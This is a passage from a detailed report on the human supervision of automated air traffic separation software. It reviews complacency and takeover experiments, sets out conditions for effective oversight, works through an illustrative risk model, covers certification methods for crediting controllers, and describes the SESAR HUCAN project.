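Finally, traffic control software has to act far more often than Auto GCAS. Auto GCAS succeeded 1,670 times in a row in testing, but its true failure rate could still be as high as about one in 560, at the usual 95% confidence level. That is impressive for a last resort that a pilot may never need. But in the NASA simulation of heavy traffic, the software sent aircraft 288 changes in four hours without involving a controller, or 72 an hour across all the sectors. At a failure rate of one in 560, it would send a faulty change roughly every eight hours. Most of these would probably not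 lead to a loss of separation, but at level 4 no controller would be checking for the ones that did.

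## What experiments show about watching reliable automation

At level 3, the controller's main job is to catch such faulty clearances. The better the software, the fewer there are to catch, and psychologists have long suspected that people are bad at watching for rare events. Experiments mostly support this, though more clearly for students than for trained controllers.

### Bainbridge's argument

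*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), the classic account of the problem, is mainly about industrial plants but includes some examples from the cockpit. Bainbridge argued that designers automate every task they can and leave the rest to the operator. The operator then has to watch the automation and take over when it fails, and automation makes people worse at both tasks.

Bainbridge based the claim about watching on laboratory studies of vigilance, in which even highly motivated people could not watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happened on it. An alarm therefore has to do the basic monitoring, but then someone has to notice when the alarm stops working. Making operators keep a log does not help much, since people can write down numbers without taking them in.

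Even an alert operator would have difficulty supervising a computer. Plants install computers because they decide faster than people and take more into account, so an operator cannot check each decision as the computer makes it and can at best judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge called this supervision "an impossible task". It is not quite impossible in air traffic control, because a controller can see that a clearance will leave two aircraft 3 miles apart without knowing how the software chose it. But the controller also has to check the clearance against the other aircraft in the sector, which takes time.

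Taking over from automation requires skills that fade without use. An experienced plant operator moves a process to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. After a long period of only watching, the experienced operator may perform like the beginner, and may be unable to tell whether an odd response comes from a fault in the plant or from their own clumsy handling. This loss matters most in emergencies, which call for more skill than ordinary work.

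An operator also needs a mental picture of the process, made up more of predictions and plans than of raw readings. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually run plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build this picture. In the head-on example, the controller had one minute to understand the situation. A single conflict requires less background than a whole plant, but a controller with only that minute will know little about the rest of the sector.

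Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. Suppose separation software has a poor wind forecast and keeps correcting the spacing between aircraft with small speed changes. The traffic would look orderly until one aircraft could not fly any slower. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously", which is difficult if they act without alerting anyone.

Operators may not want to monitor automation either. Bainbridge knew of a plant where operators switched the process to manual on the night shift unless managers were present. She also suspected that the automation of her day depended on people who had learned the work by hand, and that their successors would lack the same skills. Many of the Master Plan's controllers in 2045 would be such successors.

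### Missing what the software misses

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported what they called the first empirical evidence of how complacency affects performance. Over four half-hour sessions, 40 people used a simple flight simulation on a personal computer. They kept a target centred and managed the fuel by hand, while software watched the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. They also had to catch the malfunctions that the software missed. The software's reliability stayed constant for some participants and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant software were substantially worse than the others at noticing its failures.

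Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, described one such experiment in more detail. Twenty-four adults monitored four gauges, with 16 malfunctions every ten minutes. The highly reliable software caught 14 of them (87.5%) and the less reliable software caught 9 (56.25%). When the software missed one, the participant had ten seconds to press the right key. All participants knew the software was imperfect and that they had to supervise it.

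The group whose software varied was soon catching more than 80% of the failures, while the detection rate of the group with constant software stayed low. When the researchers switched the software off for the last 20 minutes, the constant group improved but did not catch up with the other group.

Within the constant group, participants were no better at catching failures with the poor software than with the good, even though seven failures every ten minutes gave them plenty of reminders that the poor software was unreliable. The researchers concluded that consistency, more than the level of reliability, made people stop checking. That is awkward for air traffic control, where a provider would want software to be as consistent as possible. But even the "high" reliability in this experiment was far below what a provider would accept, and the result may not hold at 99.9% reliability.

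In another test in the 1993 study, participants' only task was to watch for malfunctions. They caught failures very well, whether or not the software's reliability varied. Evidently they could recognise a failure, and missed so many in the main experiment because they were looking at something else. This is partly reasonable, since a person with three tasks should spend less time on the one that software usually handles.

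A level 3 controller who hands nine aircraft to the automation and keeps six is in much the same position as the participants with several tasks. The six aircraft need decisions and the nine usually don't, so the nine get less attention. This may be why one Maastricht controller in the 2024 Delft experiment was surprised by an alert for an automated flight. A provider could have some controllers only supervise, but that would save less labour, and the provider would still have to deal with the half-hour limit on vigilance.

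### Recovering after a failure

A person who notices a failure still has to recover from it. In the 1995 study that introduced their five-level scale, Endsley and Kiris had people do a navigation task with the help of an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to reach a recommendation. They also measured situation awareness, roughly how well a person understands what is going on and what will happen next. When the expert system failed, low awareness was associated with slower decisions. How much awareness people lost depended largely on how much control they had kept.

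Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing of information. To choose a turn, a controller has to compare two tracks and estimate where they will cross. A controller who watches the software choose the turn sees the same tracks but doesn't have to compare them, and may remember little about them a minute later.

Professional air traffic controllers are affected too. In *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) gave experienced controllers an aid that detected conflicts between aircraft. The controllers worked with simulated Free Flight traffic, in which pilots share responsibility for decisions with controllers. When the aid was reliable, it improved their performance and reduced their workload. When it was inaccurate, they detected a particular conflict better without it. Because this comparison concerns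 one conflict, it is weak evidence of how large the effect would be in general.

The best recent numbers come from *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025), in which 204 students supervised simulated air traffic for three half-hour sessions, with about eight aircraft in the sector at a time. For half the students, the software resolved conflicts itself by sending one aircraft up 1,000 feet. For the other half, it highlighted aircraft at the same height on converging paths, and the students decided which pairs were in conflict and what to do. Both versions dealt with 24 conflicts and missed the same six.

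Students whose software resolved conflicts took 12.1 seconds longer to fix the conflicts it missed, although they did not overlook significantly more of them. In the head-on example, the distance between the two aircraft shrinks by about 3 miles in that time. The first takeover would still succeed, but with a smaller margin the delay could make a takeover fail. Students using the version that only highlighted aircraft intervened more often when there was no conflict.

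### More traffic than a person can handle

In these experiments, people had to take over tasks they could do by hand. Researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center, including Thomas Prevot and Jeffrey Homola, studied air traffic too heavy to control by hand. In an August 2007 experiment described by Homola (2008), four recently retired controllers and five students with aviation knowledge resolved conflicts at one, two and three times the normal traffic. Software detected the conflicts in every condition, but the help with resolving them ranged from tools for planning a solution by hand to full automation.

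A later NASA simulation, *A Controller-in-the Loop Simulation of Ground-Based Automated Separation Assurance*, came closer to level 4. The software found conflicts, resolved those it could, and alerted controllers to the rest. Controllers monitored the software and handled the exceptions.

The NASA team also compared different levels of automation, from methods close to those of the time to nearly full automation. Overall performance was best at the highest level, where controllers handled twice the peak traffic of that time and rated the arrangement highly acceptable. But some aircraft lost separation, so the operation was not always safe.

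*Automated Air Traffic Control Operations with Weather and Time-Constraints* (Prevot, 2011) reports on fifteen active and recently retired controllers and supervisors who worked with automated separation over four afternoons in early 2010. More aircraft flew into storm cells when storms grew while aircraft also had to meet tight arrival times. Prevot nevertheless concluded that, with further refinement, automated separation could routinely achieve things that are not possible today.

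The trouble with the storms could have come from a conflict between avoiding storms and arriving on time, rather than from inattentive controllers. An aircraft that has to arrive on time has less freedom to fly around a storm. A scope with separate limits for storms and arrival times could fail to account for this conflict.

Higher traffic also removes the usual fallback of manual control. Once a sector holds 30 or more aircraft, a controller cannot keep all of them in mind without automated help, so no controller, however alert, can separate them by hand if the software fails. Bainbridge advised that if people cannot respond in time to very fast failures in a plant, the automatic response has to be reliable, and that if this is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, the plant should not be built. The same advice applies here. A provider that uses level 4 to double a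 sector's traffic can still rely on the controller to handle exceptions, but not to take over when the software fails.

Automation doesn't always reduce workload. In an American simulation with certified air traffic controllers, more automation lowered their awareness and increased their workload. Yet where expert observers saw a difference in performance, they rated it better under the more automated conditions.

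### Does more automation mean a harder fall?

Onnasch and colleagues published a meta-analysis of earlier experiments in 2014. According to Griffiths and colleagues' summary, it found that a higher degree of automation reduced workload and improved routine performance, but also reduced awareness and made people worse at taking over after a failure. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

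"Degree" here combines how much the automation does with which of the four functions it performs. The effect should appear mainly when automation goes from analysing information to choosing or carrying out actions. In the Master Plan, automation does this by level 2, so if the meta-analysis is right, the effect applies to both levels 3 and 4.

Jamieson and Skraaning dispute that this trade-off is a general rule, because they did not find it in realistic control-room work. Much of the laboratory evidence comes from people with an hour or two of training who work alone on a simplified task. Professional operators have colleagues, procedures and years of practice, any of which might help them recover from a failure. They also have many more tasks, so automating one may leave them as involved as before.

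Evidence from air traffic control is mixed. Metzger and Parasuraman found that experienced controllers performed worse when the automation failed, whereas the students in the 2025 experiment were slower after a failure but not significantly less accurate. The students did not report significantly less work with the more automated version, so its benefit was uncertain too.

In *Mapping the Human Performance Envelope Through Multivariate Information Transfer*, Borghini, Latrach and colleagues (2026) tested professional controllers with more than fifteen aircraft in the sector and up to three conflicts at once. The controllers worked for eight minutes with a high level of automation, then eight with tools like today's, then eight with the automation restored but faulty, so that it sometimes marked a conflict as handled without resolving it. Performance did not differ significantly between the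 three phases.

This is weak support for Jamieson and Skraaning. Technical problems left only 17 controllers in the analysis, and a study that small could easily miss an effect as large as the one Griffiths and colleagues found with 204 students. The measure of performance was also indirect. It combined an expert's rating, the controller's own rating and how quickly the controller answered a question on the screen, but did not count how many of the unresolved conflicts the controllers caught. All the controllers went through the phases in the same order, so by the time the faults appeared they had already handled the traffic by hand for eight minutes, which should have helped them by Bainbridge's reasoning.

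The trade-off is therefore well supported for lightly trained people working alone but uncertain for professional teams. Until larger studies with controllers resolve this, a provider would be wise to assume that the trade-off exists. A provider that wrongly assumes there is no trade-off may not find out until the software fails, whereas one that wrongly assumes there is a trade-off will have paid for some unnecessary training.

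### Remedies

Practice has the best support. Bainbridge suggested that operators briefly control the process by hand in every shift or, if that is impractical, train on a simulator. A simulator cannot reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so she wanted training to teach general strategies rather than set responses. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation*, which presents a computer simulation of human attention, treats occasionally returning control to the operator as a known way to prevent complacency.

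Manual skill helps after a failure too. In another simulation of air traffic control, people who were better at finding conflicts by hand were faster and more accurate when the automation failed. But skill left a substantial part of the differences in their performance unexplained, so practice alone is unlikely to be enough.

Designers can also build practice into the work by switching tasks between the person and the software. In a separate test, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues had participants do three tasks by hand for ten minutes, automated one for the next ten, and then returned it to manual control. They repeated this cycle four times. While one task was automated, participants did better at steering and at watching the gauges, and their performance showed no lasting drop when they took back the automated task. The benefit shrank as participants gained practice, and each version of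 the test had only six participants. Participants also supervised the automated task poorly, reporting afterwards that they had noticed between 25% and 50% of its small deviations.

A more ambitious idea is to change the level of automation according to the person's condition. In the 2025 experiment, students rated their workload, fatigue and trust every three minutes on a ten-point scale. For each point that workload rose above a student's own average, the student was 1.75 times less likely to resolve a conflict the software had missed. For fatigue, the figure was 1.40. A rise in trust made the student 1.36 times more likely to resolve the conflict, but in the same team's previous experiment it had made people slower. A system that changed the level of automation according to trust would have needed opposite rules in the two experiments.

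Ratings every three minutes would also be a nuisance in a real control room. Borghini and colleagues used electrodes on the controllers' scalps to estimate workload, attention, stress, vigilance and effort. They calculated how strongly changes in each predicted changes in the others. These links were stronger at the controllers' best moments than at their worst. But overall, the resulting score did not differ significantly between working and faulty automation, so nobody could have used it to tell that the software had failed. The researchers also picked out the best and worst moments afterwards. To be useful for a takeover, the score would have to predict poor performance several minutes ahead.

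Software that behaves more like the controller might be easier to supervise. Bainbridge argued that if people have to check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should use methods and a pace they can follow, even if that is less efficient. In *Strategic Conformance*, Westin (2017) explored whether controllers accept automation more readily when it matches their individual way of solving problems. Part of this work belonged to the SESAR project MUFASA. A later SESAR project, MAHALO, combined the same idea with explanations of the software's solutions.

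Whether a controller accepts a solution is a poor test of supervision, because a solution in the controller's own style may get less scrutiny and may miss the same things the controller would have missed. At level 4, a safeguarder who isn't watching won't read explanations when the software acts. Explanations would be more useful at a handover, when the controller needs to know the purpose of the software's actions.

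Tools that guide operators' attention have similar limits. Bainbridge thought that operators need alarms for rare events, "if necessary even alarms on alarms", but warned that too many flashing lights confuse people. In the 2025 experiment, the highlighting did not mark the six conflicts that the software missed. In the study by Borghini and colleagues, controllers had a tool that hid some information about aircraft the software classified as irrelevant. If the software misclassifies an aircraft, such a tool hides the information a controller would need to notice the error.

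The early complacency experiments suggest that making software less consistent could reduce complacency. Bainbridge had already warned against adding artificial failures to a working system, because operators would stop trusting it. In air traffic control, a deliberate software error would also put real aircraft at risk. Controllers can face such failures safely in a simulator, but they expect something to go wrong there.

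### Failures that come too often

Researchers need failures to study, so they make automation fail far more often than any provider would allow.

| Experiment | Participants | Time with automation | How often the automation failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parasuraman and colleagues, 1992 | 24 adults | 100 minutes | Every 5 minutes at high reliability, every 86 seconds at low |
| Griffiths and colleagues, 2025 | 204 students | 90 minutes | Every 15 minutes on average |
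| Borghini and colleagues, 2026 | 17 controllers | 16 minutes | Repeatedly in the last 8 minutes |

Even if the software made a mistake about every eight hours, as in the earlier estimate for heavy traffic, each participant would have to watch for about 47 hours to see six mistakes. A system fit for service would have to make mistakes much less often. If it made one every 1,000 hours, a controller who supervised it for 1,200 hours a year would see about one a year.

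Experiments with frequent failures probably make people look more vigilant than they would be at work. When researchers had people fly a simulated aircraft by hand and watch for a single failure over three sessions, realistic levels of reliability severely impaired their monitoring, which got worse as they became more used to the system. But most participants in these laboratory studies were not controllers, and a professional who knows the sector and has a colleague at the next screen might do better than a student.

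Detection rates for rare failures are also hard to measure. If each participant sees only one failure, researchers get one data point per person. If 10 out of 20 controllers catch it, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 70%, which is too wide a range for planning. This problem is worst for professional controllers, whose performance matters most, because they are difficult to recruit in large numbers.

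Most importantly, nearly all of these experiments tested supervision. Participants knew they were supposed to watch the automation, as at level 3, whereas the safeguarder in the Master Plan's chart is only on call. The NASA simulation in which software alerted controllers to exceptions came closest to testing the on-call role, but those controllers were also monitoring the traffic.

In another NASA experiment, the radar display hid all the aircraft until the software detected a potential conflict, so that researchers could study how controllers resolve conflicts when they don't have to find them first. Researchers could use the same display to test a safeguarder if requests came hours apart and the controllers had other work in between.

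## When human supervision counts as a protection

To count a controller as a protection, a provider has to show that the controller would catch the software's errors often enough, and early enough to correct them. A job description that says the controller supervises the software is not enough evidence. The experiments suggest that detection depends on the task, the person and how often the software fails, so the provider needs conditions it can check in its own control room.

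### Conditions a provider can check

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, treat oversight as a way to reduce risk and set four conditions for a person to do it effectively. The person needs the power to change what the system does or what results from it. They need to know enough about the situation to see what to do and when. They also need enough self-control to choose an action and carry it out, and they have to want to do the job properly.

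A level 3 controller who can override any decision has the power to act, as long as the override works. Sterz and colleagues warn against "pseudo-options", such as a broken stop button. An override would also be a pseudo-option if it stopped the software but never reached the pilot because the data link had failed. Level 4 controllers may have the same controls but have no reason to use them until they learn that something is wrong.

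Ensuring that the controller has the necessary knowledge is harder. At level 3, seeing the software's clearance first can bias the controller's judgment of whether it is safe. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a judge who sees a computer's estimate that a defendant is likely to reoffend, and then pays more attention to evidence that fits it. One remedy is to decide before seeing the output, but a controller who did this for every conflict would save no work. At level 4, the controller knows almost nothing about individual clearances until the system makes a request.

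Self-control includes the ability to keep paying attention. Sterz and colleagues describe someone overseeing a fleet of driverless vehicles, a job so dull that any normal person's mind would wander, and they count such oversight as ineffective. Supervising reliable software at level 3 could easily become just as dull. A level 4 controller only has to be fit for work and within reach.

Controllers rarely mean harm, but their intentions can still conflict with their duty to supervise. They may favour the aircraft they handle themselves, or let a doubtful decision stand if they have to write a report each time they overrule the system. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops and research into job design, suggests that motivating and satisfying work makes suitable intentions more likely.

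The conditions also affect one another. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment on drone oversight in which participants without a meaningful choice felt they knew less and had less to do with a crash than participants with a meaningful choice. The result concerns how people felt, so it does not show that those without a choice would have missed more errors.

In air traffic control, human supervision must meet two further conditions to count as a protection. First, the controller must have enough time to take over. Sterz and colleagues treat time pressure as weakening a person's knowledge and power, but a provider can check it directly by comparing the time available with the time a slow takeover needs. Second, the controller needs information that does not come from the automation or its data sources. Otherwise, the controller will be no better able than the software to detect a false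 position.

| Condition | Possible check | Level 3 | Level 4, on call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power to act | Send corrections with the data link switched off | Available at any time | Available, but usually only after a request |
| Knowledge | Freeze the screen and ask what each aircraft will do next | Patchy for automated flights | Very little before a request |
| Self-control | Compare detection early and late in a quiet shift | Doubtful for long periods | Fit for work and within reach |
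| Fitting intentions | Look for penalties or extra work after an override | Own aircraft may come first | May put off a small correction |
| Time to act | Time slow takeovers, not average ones | Depends on how early the error shows | Depends on how early the request comes |
| Independent information | Trace each position on the screen to its source | Often the same data as the software | Often the same data as the software |

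Sterz and colleagues define oversight as supervising the system and treat monitoring its performance as a separate task. A safeguarder who checks only that the radar feed and the computers are working is therefore not overseeing the system's decisions.

Sterz and colleagues leave open how much power or knowledge is enough, because this depends on the context. A risk calculation can give a rough estimate.

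### A simple risk model

Unsafe clearances can come from two sources. The software may make a mistake inside its scope, or it may meet a situation outside its scope and handle it badly. The hourly rate at which unsafe actions get past both the monitor and the human is then:

R = a·m + b·[(1 − d)·m + d·h]

| Symbol | Meaning | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| a | Unsafe actions inside the scope, per hour | 10⁻⁶ |
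| b | Situations outside the scope that the software would handle unsafely, per hour | 10⁻³ |
| m | Chance that a human misses an error without a prompt | 0.9 |
| d | Chance that the monitor detects the exit from the scope | 0.999 |
| h | Chance that a requested takeover fails | 0.001 |

These values are invented to show how the model works. Over a million hours, the software makes one unsafe decision inside its scope, and the human misses it 90% of the time, which contributes 0.9 events. The software also meets 1,000 situations outside its scope that it would handle unsafely. The monitor misses one of these, and the human probably misses it too, which adds another 0.9. The monitor catches the other 999 and requests a takeover each time, and about one of those takeovers fails. The total is about 2.8 events per million hours, or 2.8 × 10⁻⁶ per hour.

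The provider could bring this down to about 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ either by making the human much more attentive, so that m falls from 0.9 to 0.5, or by improving the monitor, so that d rises from 0.999 to 0.9999. Improving the monitor may well be easier, since engineers can test it on thousands of simulated exits overnight, whereas the experiments show no dependable way to make people that much better at watching.

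Requested takeovers affect R even more. If h were 0.01 instead of 0.001, R would rise to about 11.8 × 10⁻⁶. At level 4, most of the unsafe situations in this example lead to a request, so a provider would gain more from rehearsing takeovers than from asking the safeguarder to glance at the screen more often.

R counts events that reach the safety nets, including some that the nets would stop. Specialists have disagreed over whether a safety assessment may take credit for the nets. Brooker (2004), in *Why the Eurocontrol Safety Regulation Commission Policy on Safety Nets*, criticized a policy that required air traffic management to meet its safety target without help from alerts such as the short-term conflict alert. According to Eurocontrol's *EAM 4 / GUI 6*, questions from the industry later showed that the policy needed modifying. Leaving the nets out is the cautious choice here, especially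 because they may share a fault with the software.

### When the layers share their data

The model multiplies the chance that the monitor misses an exit by the chance that the human misses the error. This is valid only if the two failures are independent. If the same cause can make both fail, the calculated chance of a joint failure will be too low.

Suppose one in 100 of the situations outside the scope involves false satellite positions, as in the earlier example. Because the monitor and the controller share the same data, neither detects any of these ten events per million hours. R rises from 2.8 to about 12.8 per million hours.

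A more alert controller would hardly help. Even if m fell to 0.1 in every other case, R would still be about 11.2 per million hours. Ground-based safety nets would be little help either because, according to *Safety Nets*, a page in the online aviation safety library SKYbrary, they run mainly on surveillance data.

Aircraft certification deals with the same problem. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, guidance on the safety of aircraft systems, gives an example where two failures together would be catastrophic. If one can lie hidden for a thousandth of the time, the other may occur no more than about once in a million flight hours, which keeps the combination to about once in a billion flight hours. But the guidance also tells applicants to consider whether several failures could have a common cause. An air traffic provider could do this by tracing every position from the sensor through the software,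 monitor, alerts and screen, and marking where the paths meet.

### How safety assessments credit human action

Aircraft certification gives credit for human action on an all-or-nothing basis. If a design is safe only because the crew will respond to a failure, FAA guidance asks the manufacturer for three checks:

- The system provides the necessary indication in all the relevant conditions.
- The crew will recognise the indication.
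- The crew can reasonably be expected to complete the action successfully and in time.

If people can recognise the signal and the action does not overload them, analysts may treat the action as "satisfactorily accomplished". In the risk model, that would mean setting h to zero. If the action fails the checks, the manufacturer has to change the task or the system. The guidance calls for specialist judgment, backed by simulator or flight tests in complex cases, because numerical estimates of crew error are "not currently considered feasible".

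Relying on the crew to respond to a failure also affects how reliable the equipment has to be. FlightGlobal quotes EASA as explaining that crew action can reduce the severity of a failure, which changes the system's safety objectives. A wrong assumption about the crew can therefore lead to equipment that fails too often and a crew that cannot cope when it does. After the 737 MAX accidents, an industry working group reviewed the safety recommendations on human factors. The General Aviation Manufacturers Association's report (GAMA, 2023) lists assumptions about flight crews, pilot response times and the choice of representative pilots among its twelve main topics.

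The three checks apply to aircraft, but they are also a useful test for air traffic control. A level 3 supervisor usually gets no signal that a clearance is unsafe. The FAA accepts that an aircraft's own behaviour, such as buffeting, can serve as a warning, so a provider might argue that a track turning towards another aircraft is enough warning. The provider would then have to show that controllers recognise it, which the experiments give most reason to doubt.

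A level 4 request is a much clearer signal. But the FAA expects the sensors and logic behind an indication to "always detect the situations", and a monitor is least likely to do this for conditions that nobody listed. The FAA also treats the loss of a warning as a failure in itself. By the same reasoning, the loss of a scope monitor should end silent action even when the software that separates aircraft still works.

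European air traffic management has taken a more numerical approach. Kirwan, Gibson and Hickling (2008) explain in *Human error data collection as a precursor* that safety cases there require quantified risk assessments, which need figures for human error. *Application of the CARA HRA Tool to Air Traffic Management Safety Cases*, by Gibson and Kirwan, describes a method for producing them. The analyst matches a controller's task to one on a standard list, starts with the error probability given there, and raises it for conditions such as time pressure or poor training.

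| Controller's task | Chance of error |
|---|---|
| Respond to a unique and trusted alarm with sound and light | 0.0004 |
| Respond to a visual change on the display | 0.13 |
| Notice an unanticipated change on the radar display | 0.3 |
| Solve a conflict of some complexity | 0.01 (provisional) |
| Solve a complex conflict under time pressure | 0.19 |

A controller is 750 times more likely to miss the unanticipated change than to miss the trusted alarm. This supports the emphasis on clear requests at level 4. The method also lets the analyst multiply an error probability by up to 3 for low vigilance. That would raise the 0.3 to 0.9, the same as m in the example. The match is partly luck, since the 0.3 covers events such as an unexpected change in an aircraft's displayed height, and an unsafe clearance could be easier or harder to spot.

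The value of h in the example looks much too optimistic, because a controller who takes over must solve the problem as well as respond to the alarm. With the provisional figure for a conflict of some complexity, h is about 0.0104 and R rises to about 12 per million hours. With the figure for a complex conflict under time pressure, h is about 0.19 and R is about 190 per million hours, nearly 70 times the original result. An easily noticed request is of little use if the controller has too little time to solve the conflict.

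Gibson and Kirwan applied the method to 27 tasks in three safety cases. In one case, the results were mostly within a factor of ten of those from an older method, which is encouraging but leaves a wide margin. EUROCONTROL was still reviewing the method at the time and had not released it. The list of conditions that can raise the error rate includes "trust in system" but gives no value for it. This is a serious gap for level 3, where supervisors may miss errors because they have come to trust the software.

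### Measuring detection with planted errors

The provider can measure m for its own controllers by planting errors in a simulator. A test team replaces some of the software's clearances with unsafe ones at unpredictable times and records whether the controllers step in. The team should count a catch only if the correction comes early enough to keep the aircraft apart. It should also count unnecessary interventions, because a controller who overrides everything would catch every error.

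The planted errors have to resemble mistakes the software might make. A clearance that sends two aircraft at each other is easy to spot, so using it would overstate how well controllers catch errors. An early version of the software that lacks a local rule, as in de Rooij's 2025 experiment, would be a better test. Sterz and colleagues note that training with system errors can help people recognise them later. But the test should use different errors from the training, or it will measure how well controllers remember the training.

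Even a perfect score is weak evidence if it comes from few trials. If the true value of m were 0.1, a controller would have a 4% chance of catching 30 errors in a row (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04). About 30 trials without a miss therefore support only the claim that m is below 0.1, at 95% confidence. To support the claim that m is below 0.01, the provider needs about 300 trials without a miss. If the controller misses one error, the provider needs 46 trials instead of about 30 to support the claim that m is below 0.1.

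The time this takes depends on how often the errors appear. At one error every two hours, 30 trials take 60 hours and 300 take 600. But errors that frequent would probably make the controllers look more vigilant than they are, as in the experiments. At one error every 40 hours, 30 trials would take 1,200 hours and 300 would take 12,000. A provider could run part of the test at each rate to see how much detection drops when errors are rarer, and then choose a value of m worse than the one it measured.

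Pooling results from many controllers saves each of them time but gives only an average. If 30 controllers each catch one planted error, the average m is probably below 0.1, although one of them might be much worse. Repeated tests of the same person or scenario add less information than the same number of independent trials, since controllers may learn what to look for.

Testing takeovers has the same problem. To show that h is below 0.001, as in the example, the provider would need about 3,000 takeover requests with no failures. With a more practical 300, it could claim only that h is below 0.01, and R could then be four times as high. Testing can therefore support only modest credit for a human, however reliable that human is.

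### When level 3 needs the assurance of level 4

Suppose the provider will accept one uncaught unsafe action inside the scope every ten million hours. If supervisors miss 10% of unsafe actions, the software can take one every million hours and still meet that limit. If they miss 90%, it can take only one every nine million hours, which is nearly the same as the one every ten million it would be allowed with nobody watching.

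A system labelled level 3 therefore needs the assurance of level 4 if its supervisor seldom detects errors. Its software has to be almost as reliable as if it acted alone. It also needs a defined scope, a monitor that detects when it leaves that scope, a clear request for the supervisor to take over, and a tested takeover, because the supervisor is unlikely to notice the exit without help.

EASA applies similar reasoning to the AI-based tools that approved organisations use. A tool may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. A supervisor who misses nine errors in ten does not meet that condition. If people rely on the output in safety-related work without full, independent verification, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk.

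To show with 95% confidence that software makes no more than one unsafe decision in nine million hours, a test would have to run for about 27 million hours without an error. The FAA accepts that nobody can test a complex aircraft system in every possible state, so it allows manufacturers to rely on a disciplined development process, with requirements, checks and verification that become stricter as the possible consequences become more severe. A provider would need a similar process for its separation software, with additional methods for any part that learns from data.

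Level 3 may still be worthwhile, even though the provider pays for both a supervisor and software that hardly needs one. A supervisor who misses most errors may still take over faster than someone on call, because they already know the traffic. In the example, cutting h from 0.001 to 0.0005 reduces R by as much as cutting m from 0.9 to 0.65. The provider can claim this benefit too, as long as it measures takeovers separately and doesn't assume that a quick takeover proves good supervision.

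The credit given for human supervision can also vary with the type of error. Controllers might catch nearly every clearance that produces an obvious conflict within five minutes but miss most of those that break an obscure local rule. The provider could then accept a higher rate of the first type of error from the software but require level 4 assurance against the second.

### Harms that no model lists

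A controller may also prevent accidents that the model leaves out. For instance, if a pilot mentions smoke, the controller might clear a path to the nearest airport. Nobody considered such situations when setting a and b, so a low value of R could lead a provider to remove a controller whose benefit was greater than measured.

The potential benefit is large compared with the risks in the example. If controllers prevented one unlisted loss of separation every 100,000 hours, that would be ten per million hours, more than three times the original R. The argument is stronger for level 3 than for level 4, since a controller who isn't watching will prevent few unlisted harms. A provider that accepts the argument should keep supervisors attentive and should not treat a safeguarder as a substitute for them.

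So far, there is little evidence that people handle unusual cases better than machines. Sterz and colleagues report a hope that they will, but describe the overall evidence as mixed. They cite operators who caught errors by automated systems, and note that people also overrule systems that are right. The controllers in De Rooij's study faced an unlisted problem, a missing letter of agreement, and fewer than half of them prevented an alert.

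Better evidence could come from records of interventions. For each one, analysts would check whether any listed condition had warned of the problem, then replay the traffic in a simulator without the controller's action. If aircraft lose separation in the replay, the intervention counts as a rescue. Analysts should do the same for interventions that made matters worse and subtract those from the number of rescues. They should also replay a sample of traffic in which no one intervened, because a list of rescues leaves out the problems that controllers missed.

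The records would have to cover many sectors. A sector that runs the night-time scope for six hours a night produces about 2,200 hours a year, so at one rescue every 100,000 hours it would have one about every 46 years. Simulator trials could show sooner whether controllers can handle surprises, if people who did not build the software designed them. The operational records would still be needed to show how often such events occur.

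### What HUCAN proposes

The SESAR project HUCAN tried to work out how authorities should approve highly automated systems. According to SESAR's *HUCAN*, the project ran from September 2023 to February 2026 with just under €1 million of EU funding. It planned to produce an approval method for authorities and service providers, and design guidelines with a set of tools, according to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects.

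The project began by reviewing existing approaches. In *Challenges and new Directions for the Certification of AI and Advanced Automation*, Lanzi, Spiller and colleagues found a "human gap", meaning that certification tends to treat trust, accountability and the interaction between people and machines as general principles instead of requirements to check. They also criticised using fault trees, diagrams that combine the probabilities of separate failures, to analyse human performance. Fault trees are poorly suited to failures that depend on each other or develop over time. The risk model above has the same weakness, as the example of false positions showed.

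Lanzi and colleagues call for enforceable standards on human factors. They also want authorities to approve an automated system for a specific operational use, which may differ between locations. This would suit level 4 well. A safeguarder with ten minutes' warning in a quiet sector could be a real protection, but the same software might leave the controller too little time in a busier sector.

The later results appear in a paper by Lanzi, Spiller and colleagues, in *HUCAN*. Its main proposal is to consider certification from the start of a design, because discovering a problem late can force an expensive redesign. Each version of the design goes through a cycle with seven steps:

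1. Agree on the objectives, the limits of the assessment and the criteria for acceptable performance.
2. Describe the people, the equipment, their tasks and the assumptions behind the design.
3. Identify what can vary, from ordinary delays to rare failures.
4. Build critical scenarios from these variations.
5. Assess the scenarios with suitable methods.
6. Combine the results and decide whether the design is acceptable.
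7. If the results are too uncertain, improve the data or methods and assess again.

In the night-time sector, the third step might list storms that grow quickly, slow replies from pilots and a controller who is away from the desk. The fourth step might combine all three. The assessment covers ten areas, including safety, human factors, liability and efficiency, so that designers can see when an improvement in one makes another worse. For example, letting the safeguarder do other work might improve efficiency but make takeovers slower.

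Of the fifteen methods in HUCAN's toolbox, the most useful for measuring supervision is simulation with real people, including "Wizard of Oz" trials, in which a hidden person plays the automation. A provider could use these trials to test whether supervisors notice planted errors before the software is finished. The toolbox has no methods for assuring the learning process of AI systems, because other projects had already developed several.

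The project also compared EASA's AI guidance with SESAR's own development process. Lanzi and colleagues found that SESAR had a mature method for assessing human factors, while EASA lacked standard methods and specific measures for AI. They suggest that SESAR's assessments also measure how well people and AI work together, so that a project can later use the results as evidence for approval. Detection rates for planted errors would be a suitable measure.

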